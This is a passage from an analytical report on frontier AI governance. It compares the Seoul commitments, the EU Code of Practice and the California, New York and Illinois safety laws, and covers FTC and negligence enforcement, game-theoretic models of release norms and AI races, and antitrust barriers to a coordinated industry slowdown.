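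New York's RAISE Act ended up with nearly the same text as California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which includes death or serious injury to 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but agreed to replace most of it instead. The amending act (New York State Senate, 2026), which Hochul signed in March 2026, repeats California's finding about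 industry practice almost word for word.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Its legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July, as CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reported. Developers don't have to register with the state until January 2027 or meet the law's framework and audit requirements until January 2028. As of December 2026, New York's act has not taken effect either, so California's is the only one of the three in force.

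### What the laws copied, added and left out

The table follows the main clauses from the Seoul commitments into the Code and the three state laws.

| Clause | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Give it to the Commission; publish a summary where needed | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it, from 2028 |
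| Thresholds | Set levels of intolerable risk | Set measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Describe the approach | Describe the approach "in detail" | Describe the approach |
| Safeguards | Keep risk below the thresholds | Keep risk acceptable | Describe the approach | Describe the approach "in detail" | Describe the approach |
| No release if risk stays too high | Promised | Required of signatories | No such duty | No such duty | No such duty |
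| Incident reports | None | Within 2 to 15 days, by severity | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | "As appropriate" | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose any use | Disclose any use | Annual audit, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Largest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

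The state laws drew their required topics from the companies' own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies and finds that they commonly cover capability thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards, accountability and updates. California's SB 53 includes all of these among the ten topics that a framework must address. It also lets developers publish the information required at each release in a system card, which they already produce. The Seoul signatories had already agreed to explain changes in their approach publicly, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days.

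The laws are much less strict about what a developer writes under each heading. A California developer has to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, and it may set a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. The EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, which prevents the opposite evasion of listing only tiers that the company's models have already passed.

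Legislators mostly added ways to detect and punish failures. All three states set a penalty for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, which can arise long before a release. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. California and Illinois protect employees who report a substantial danger and require large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel.

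Under the definition of an incident, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, although a stolen model is dangerous well before anyone is hurt. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would correct this. It uses almost the same definition but drops that condition, so the theft alone would count.

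New York and Illinois also added a registration requirement. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of supervision costs. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details and gives the agency no grounds to refuse a dangerous model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

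Illinois went furthest by requiring developers to undergo an audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and writes a report that the developer publishes with redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States and expects a shortage of qualified auditors, since accountants lack the safety expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience. The auditor will judge whether a developer obeyed the act, which includes following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

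The most important omission from the state laws is a duty not to release unreasonably dangerous models. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code lets signatories proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Legislators in California and New York considered banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, but neither ban became law.

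A company's own promise can partly fill the gap. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold without a particular safeguard, then releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue for breach of the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it. But the company could instead amend its framework first, release the model and publish its reasons within 30 days. It is also untested which documents count as part of the framework. Anthropic, which loosened its RSP in February 2026, uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to address the legal requirements, so a promise that appears only in the RSP may be harder to enforce.

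### Why practice makes a law easier to pass

A legislator proposing a new duty can answer the objection that nobody can fulfil it by pointing to a company that already does. Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to relevant models from May 2025 and later reported that they had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It could not say the same of the higher levels, and cited a RAND study that judged the strongest standard of weight security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Existing practice shows only that measures already taken are feasible, so a law based on it tends to omit the measures that would cost most.

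Voluntary practice also produces wording that laws can reuse. Amodei told the Bletchley summit that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time for three months on Anthropic's policy, writing several drafts from scratch, and that a co-founder had spent half their time on it. Later companies and legislators could start from a finished example. Once California had turned the idea into statutory language, other states could copy the text, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a "common state-level regulatory model". In 2025 Anthropic also published its own proposed transparency law, which CSIS says it intended as a contribution to the debate over the state bills.

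Familiar wording makes a law easier to comply with, which reduces resistance from the companies it would cover. Latham & Watkins advised developers that Illinois's framework, transparency and incident rules would require only modest adjustments to programmes built for California and New York. A law that is easy to comply with may also change little. For a company that already publishes a full framework and follows it, SB 53 mainly adds required reports, protection for employees and a penalty if the company stops doing either. It requires more of a large developer that had published nothing, or whose reports were as thin as the legislature complained they were.

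A company that adopts a safeguard early has a reason to want a law requiring it. If a rival goes without the safeguard, the early adopter is at a disadvantage because it alone bears the expense. A law that requires the safeguard of both companies removes this disadvantage and costs the early adopter almost nothing extra. The early adopter can therefore support regulation out of self-interest as well as conviction, and Anthropic did endorse SB 53 before Newsom signed it. This self-interest is also a reason not to take an early adopter's advice uncritically, because a company that helps to write a rule may choose safeguards that suit its own products and burden its competitors. SB 53 limits this danger for small companies, since its main duties fall only on developers above the revenue threshold.

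These mechanisms can weaken a law as well as help it pass. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" passed. California's statute, which was modelled on what companies did, gave New York's governor a ready-made alternative to a bill that would have banned some releases, and so became an argument against requiring more of companies.

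### Enforcing a promise under existing law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on broken promises under Section 5 of its founding act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. To prove deception, the commission has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company doesn't have to promise safety, but if it tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and then doesn't, the FTC can bring a case based on that promise.

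The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement on companies' voluntary promises. In the 1990s websites began publishing privacy policies that no general federal law required, and the commission treated breaches of those policies as deception. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach, but it can obtain an order, and violations of the order carry civil penalties. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges of violating it.

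In 2026 the commission turned to frontier developers. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026) then reported formal demands to both companies in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's anonymously sourced account, says the demands were more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

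The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission may compare what the companies told the public with what they did, as it would in a deception case. The demands gather evidence but do not establish that either company broke the law. A case about catastrophic risk would also be awkward for a consumer agency. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may never have read the seller's policy on biological weapons, and the people most at risk from a breach may not be customers. The commission could instead use its power over unfair practices, which doesn't require a broken promise, but it would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

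SB 53 removes the difficulty about consumers because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they would influence a purchase, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. State attorneys general can also enforce their own states' consumer protection laws. In June 2026 a group of states began investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

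All these laws more readily punish a company for making a false promise than for making none. Negligence law, by contrast, can judge a company that promised nothing by another company's practice. A person who sues for negligence claims that someone failed to take reasonable care, and American courts accept an industry's customs as evidence of what was reasonable. A company that follows the custom has a partial defence.

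The defence is only partial because of cases such as *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had towed barges of coal into a gale off New Jersey, and the barges sank. Working radios would have warned the crews of the weather. Only one towing line generally fitted its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner had broken no custom, but the court still held it liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt an available precaution. He later gave a general test, under which a company is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of that harm, *L*.

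Under Hand's reasoning, a court can consider a single developer's precautions even when no industry norm has formed. If one company has outside experts attack a model's safeguards for a thousand hours before release, it shows that a company of its size can bear the burden of such testing (*B*). Someone harmed by a criminal who used a rival's untested model could cite that as evidence. The victim would still have to prove that testing would have prevented the harm and that the developer should be liable for someone else's crime. How courts would rule on a frontier model is uncertain, and few victims of a cyberattack could find out which model the attacker had used.

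Legislators can preserve this route or close it. SB 53 and its counterparts make publishing a framework a minimum duty and leave duties under other laws in place, so publication is not a defence in itself. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they had caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

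### Self-regulation as a way to avoid law

That bill illustrates a less flattering account of why companies regulate themselves. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set it out in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of corporate environmental policy. In their model, an industry first chooses how far to restrain itself. The public then decides whether to organise and campaign for a law. If it does, both sides spend money to influence the result.

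Let *v* be the industry's voluntary restraint, *B*(*v*) the public's expected gain from a campaign, and *K* the cost of organising one. The gain shrinks as *v* rises, because a law would have less to fix. The public campaigns only if *B*(*v*) > *K*, so the industry can prevent a campaign by raising *v* until the two are equal. Suppose a campaign would be worth 100 if the industry did nothing, each unit of restraint reduces that by 10, and organising costs 40. Six units of restraint are then enough to prevent a campaign. If the cost of organising falls to 20, the industry needs eight. The industry will adopt these units as long as they cost it less than the law it expects and the fight over that law.

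The model predicts that companies restrain themselves more where the threat of law is greater. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on releases of toxic chemicals across US states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily the public could organise. As predicted, releases fell faster in states with more members. This is a correlation, and those states may have differed in ways the study could not fully account for.

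The paper concludes that, despite the motive for self-regulation, everyone is better off under certain conditions than if the law had passed. The public could still have campaigned for the law but chose not to, and neither side wasted money on a political fight.

Two of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. The first is that the public can observe how much firms restrain themselves. US factories had to report their toxic releases, so the public could roughly judge their restraint, but a developer's restraint is much harder to measure from outside. The second is that restraint is fixed before the public decides whether to campaign for legislation. A factory that has installed new equipment will probably keep it, but a developer can rewrite a safety framework once the threat of legislation has passed. The public would then lose the restraint that persuaded it to give up its campaign.

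### Which account fits the AI laws?

If frontier developers hoped to prevent legislation altogether, they failed in three states. In the model, an industry prevents legislation by leaving its critics too little reason to organise. Yet three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The companies' published frameworks did not satisfy these groups and, if anything, gave them something specific to demand. Congress has passed no such law, as the model would predict if the companies had succeeded in preventing one, but a deregulatory administration and a divided legislature could produce the same result whatever the companies published.

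The record on the bills gives some support to a weaker version of the account, in which companies may accept a law mirroring their practice to avoid a stricter one. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, argued that RAISE would create a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" and distract developers from existing work on risk, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported. IBM and Meta had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. CSIS records "fierce opposition" to RAISE's original requirement for outside audits, which lawmakers removed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and said the federal government should set such rules. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Illinois liability bill later offered companies similar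 alternatives.

A company could hold each of these positions in good faith. It may intend never to release a dangerous model and still object to a law that lets a court decide, after an accident, which risks were unreasonable. It may also prefer one national rule to fifty state rules simply because one is cheaper to follow.

Anthropic's record fits the prototype account better, though not perfectly. It asked for substantial changes to SB 1047, then wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53. But the transparency law it proposed was among the two lightest of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared, and the only one without security measures such as protection for model weights, which Anthropic's own policy required. Anthropic was therefore asking legislators to require less of the industry than it required of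 itself at the time. It may have realistically judged that stricter rules would not pass, or it may have wanted to keep those rules under its own control.

Changes over time are a less reliable guide to a company's motives than they seem. A company that weakens its framework when legislation becomes unlikely may have adopted it to prevent legislation, as the prevention account holds. But a company that truly wanted a law could do the same, because it would now expect to be at a disadvantage if it alone showed restraint. The company's lobbying at that moment is more informative. If it relaxes a safeguard but lobbies for a rule restoring it for everyone, it is behaving as Amodei said a prototype-builder would, which is not the case if it also opposes the rule.

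Public lobbying records provide only part of the answer. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to disclose which bills they tried to influence and how much they spent, and legislative analyses often list supporters and opponents. Neither source shows what a company asked for in private, and a company listed as a supporter may have spent months removing clauses it disliked. The best evidence would be the amendments each developer requested on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, compared with its own framework at the time. That comparison would show whether a developer that publicly promised to halt a dangerous release had privately asked lawmakers to delete a duty to do so.

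## Why might a company drop a norm it agrees with?

A company can sincerely want every developer to hold dangerous models back for testing and still release its own early. If its rivals release immediately, it loses customers by waiting and leaves the public little safer. If its rivals wait, it can take their customers by releasing first. This is a collective action problem, because all would gain if all waited, but each gains by releasing early. Breaking the norm is therefore poor evidence that a company never believed in it.

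### A two-company example

In a simple example, two developers have each finished a model of similar ability. Each decides whether to hold its model for a few months of testing or release it immediately, without knowing the other's decision. The table shows how much one company values each outcome, counting profit, public safety and anything else it cares about. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
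|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 3 | 0 |
| Company releases | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds, the company gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If the rival releases, it gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. Releasing is better in both cases, so the company doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held.

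Now suppose that a company that releases alone loses 2 because customers leave or staff resign in protest. Releasing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, and the best choice depends on *p*, the chance the company gives to its rival holding. Holding is worth 3*p*, and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding is better if 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is more than one half. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold should hold too, but it should release if a rumour lowers its estimate to 40%.

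With a penalty of size *k*, holding is the better choice when *p* > 1/*k*. A larger penalty reduces how much a company must trust its rival, but some trust is always necessary because a company faces no penalty for releasing after its rival has. A legal fine can apply to every early release, including those that follow a rival's. A fine of 2 would make releasing worth 2 if the rival holds and −1 if the rival releases, so holding would be better in both cases and neither company would have to trust the other. In this example, that is the main advantage of a law over a norm, though a regulator would still have to distinguish an early release from a properly tested one.

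Adding companies makes a norm more fragile. Suppose that a single defector eliminates the benefit of restraint, and that a company should therefore keep the norm only if the chance that *all* its rivals keep it exceeds one half. If each rival independently keeps it with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do is 0.53 with six rivals, so the company should keep the norm. With seven rivals the chance falls to 0.48, and the company should drop it. By the same arithmetic, each of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments would need more than 96% confidence in each of the other nineteen.

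These results depend heavily on the assumptions. One defector may not undo the benefit of the others' restraint if its model is weaker or has few users. The multiplication assumes that the companies decide independently, but companies that face the same officials and read the same news may well hold or release together. The payoff ranking also assumes that going first is valuable. If later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and catch up cheaply, releasing alone may be worth less than 3 even without a penalty.

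The example also has the companies choose only once, while real developers release models several times a year. Suppose the payoffs in the first table, without the penalty, apply in every round, and each company holds until the other breaks the norm, then releases at once in every later round. A company that breaks the norm gets 4 once and then 1 in each later round, instead of 3 in every round. It does better to hold if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. If it can hide the breach for one extra round, it gets the 4 twice, and the threshold rises from a third to about 0.58. Repetition therefore helps a norm survive, but less so when breaches are hard to see or when a company cares mostly about the next few months.

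### What the race models add

The two companies in the example are equally capable, which frontier developers rarely are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of differing skill to build a single very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

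For *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity predictably make the race more dangerous in this model. The effect of information is more surprising. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety according to its lead over the second team. It can be careful if the lead is long, but if the lead is narrow, it cuts precautions until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take more risks and strong teams are more careful, so the danger is greatest only if every team happens to be weak. A team that doesn't know any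 team's capabilities, including its own, has to weigh the small gain in its chance of winning from cutting precautions against the extra danger in a race it might have won anyway.

The paper notes exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

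The model assumes that there is one race with one finish and that no team can respond to what another does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about information. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their AI models, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Once the better AI model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

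If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader slows down for its own sake. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A norm can do the most good in this middle range because it gives the firms a reason to expect restraint. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would find intolerable.

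Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their progress until they deploy it. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes breaking the norm more tempting. They therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues warn against it. The two results are compatible because learning that a rival is close behind tempts a company to cut corners if it has only one chance to win, while being able to watch the rival reassures a company that can respond later. Frontier developers release AI models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis seems the better guide, unless developers come to believe that one release will decide the contest.

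Another recent model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), distinguishes three obstacles to slowing down: a company's impatience, the hazard it imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. These obstacles need different remedies. For example, a pact between developers could ease the contest, but it would not reduce a company's impatience for revenue.

People may not behave as any of these models predict. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race in which the unsafe choice always has the higher payoff within a round, but each unsafe choice adds to a risk the company faces later. People's play varied more than AI models' play, which tended towards extreme policies. Some executives may therefore keep a norm that others drop under the same incentives.

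### Why release norms are hard to keep

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a table like the one above to identify five factors that favor restraint. A company is more likely to hold back if it trusts its rivals more, if joint restraint is worth more to it (the 3 in the example), if it loses less by holding back alone (the 0), if it gains less by releasing alone (the 4), or if a general rush to release would be worse for it (the 1).

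These factors can partly substitute for each other. Suppose the penalty of 2 stays in place, but a company that holds alone gets 0.5 instead of 0. The trust it needs then falls from one half to one third. Selling restricted access raises the payoff from holding alone, because the developer earns something from vetted customers while everyone else waits.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that these companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm their failures cause. The researchers considered all three weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

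Breaches of a release norm are also hard to see. Anyone can see the date of a release, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer tested the model thoroughly or had been using it internally for months. If outsiders notice only half of the lone early releases, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 1, and a company gains nothing by holding even if it is certain that its rival will. Developers can make their conduct easier to check. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies tested each other's models for safety problems in the summer of 2025. But those models were already public, so the tests could reveal a poor release only after the fact.

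A company that has fallen behind usually gains more than the leader does by breaking the norm. The leader has customers and a reputation to protect, and its caution gives the follower a chance to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium of restraint, only the leader waits, and the follower races until it catches up. The follower adds no danger before then, because they assume that risk depends only on the most capable AI system. A norm could therefore exempt developers that are well behind. The exemption becomes a problem once they catch up, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview.

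Investors add to a company's impatience. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month OpenAI paused some model work because it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" level of danger in its safety framework. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressures. A shareholder who plans to sell soon gains little from restraint if its benefits come in later rounds. This is a reason to expect pressure, but it doesn't show that investors have forced any particular release.

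Developers blame competition. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026), an article about Anthropic narrowing its promise to delay dangerous models, reports a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. This explanation fits the theory, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to release early for other reasons.

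### Developers outside the norm

Some developers never agreed to hold anything back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, has no start-ups or smaller companies as members, according to an essay in Just Security. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, previously xAI, is not a member either. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Musk's company did join the White House accord of September 2026, along with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. None of the six is Chinese. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

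American companies use these Chinese models widely. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into this use. They concluded that companies were adopting the models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names the report's examples as the delivery company DoorDash, the home-rental company Airbnb and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

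Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each of which had cost it at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

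A developer that earns nothing from American customers can't be punished for an early release by losing their business. The House committees argue that China's government deliberately supports open-weight distribution to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. If they are right, wide use is part of the reward for releasing a model, and criticism from American rivals will matter little. The committees' chairmen want federal support for American open-weight models, so they have a reason to stress the threat, but the details of how companies use the Chinese models came from the companies themselves.

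The same evidence gives less support to the claim that caution loses customers. Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models for their price and flexibility, and summarising a support call doesn't require a model like Mythos Preview. Competition from Chinese models may still weaken a norm indirectly. If it takes revenue from the cheaper services that help pay for frontier research, developers would have more to lose from delaying their best models.

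American developers may also have more influence over outsiders than the theory assumes. Just Security describes how Chinese developers have used deceptive methods to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to such copying. A company that withholds its best model from the public also withholds it from imitators, so a delay in the United States could slow outsiders too. The size of the effect depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, and Chinese developers plainly do research of their own.

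### When an agreement to wait may be illegal

An agreement is the obvious remedy for a collective action problem, but antitrust law may forbid it. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem. The sellers would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but antitrust law stops them from agreeing not to, because their customers benefit from the war. A court could see a pact between AI developers to delay their products as much like a pact between sellers to keep prices high. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, warned of this conflict with antitrust law before any developer had proposed a coordinated slowdown of the kind now under debate.

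Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

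Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on people outside the market.

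A company that delays a model on its own judgment faces little risk under Section 1, because it has made no agreement with anyone. The risk grows as companies commit themselves to one another. In one scheme, each developer would separately hire the same auditor, whose findings would trigger a pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's products. A deeper difficulty, he notes, is that duties to notify, verification and penalties for defectors would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. In the two-company example, these same features would give a company confidence that its rival will hold.

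On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it. Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that six days after the essay, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies for alleged antitrust violations. They sued on behalf of paying customers nationwide, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

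The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs don't accuse them of inventing their safety concerns. They want triple damages, and a lawsuit like this gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to advise against conversations about coordinating, whether or not the case succeeds.

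The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which covers much more than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had proposed. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the large technology companies, similarly call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

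Other lawyers think existing law leaves more room than this debate implies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can already work together on safety in several ways, with differing degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One warned that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Guidance would reduce companies' antitrust risk but not remove it, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

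A law could remove most of the antitrust risk. Felstead observes that if a statute required developers to stop at specified capability levels, a company that complied would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. The White House accord is voluntary, so companies would find it harder to defend a joint delay on that ground.

Antitrust law can't explain every failure of restraint, because it doesn't stop a company from keeping its own promise, and rivals do cooperate when it suits them all. In April, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Each loses when a competitor copies its model, and none gains by keeping quiet about an attack. Just Security argues that fear of antitrust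 action has held back even this kind of cooperation. If so, an agreement to delay releases would probably be much harder, because each company has an incentive to defect and a court has a stronger reason to object.

### Does safety sell?

The argument so far holds only if a company loses something by waiting. Some people dispute this, arguing that customers, employees and insurers reward careful developers, so a company can gain by holding a model back whatever its rivals do. If the rewards are large enough, the collective action problem disappears, and a cautious company's success should lead others to copy it.

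*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, which build products on it. Those businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants to attract the others' customers. The provider may invest too little, because it isn't paid for all the value its safety work creates for others. Frontier developers, the companies that matter most for release norms, are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models, so the theory gives less reason to expect enough safety investment from them than from the businesses they supply.

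The evidence on customers is mostly anecdotal. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. This suggests some consumers reward a company for taking a stand. But the dispute was about what a government customer could demand, and a few days of free downloads are weak evidence of whether people would stay loyal to a company whose best model arrived three months late.

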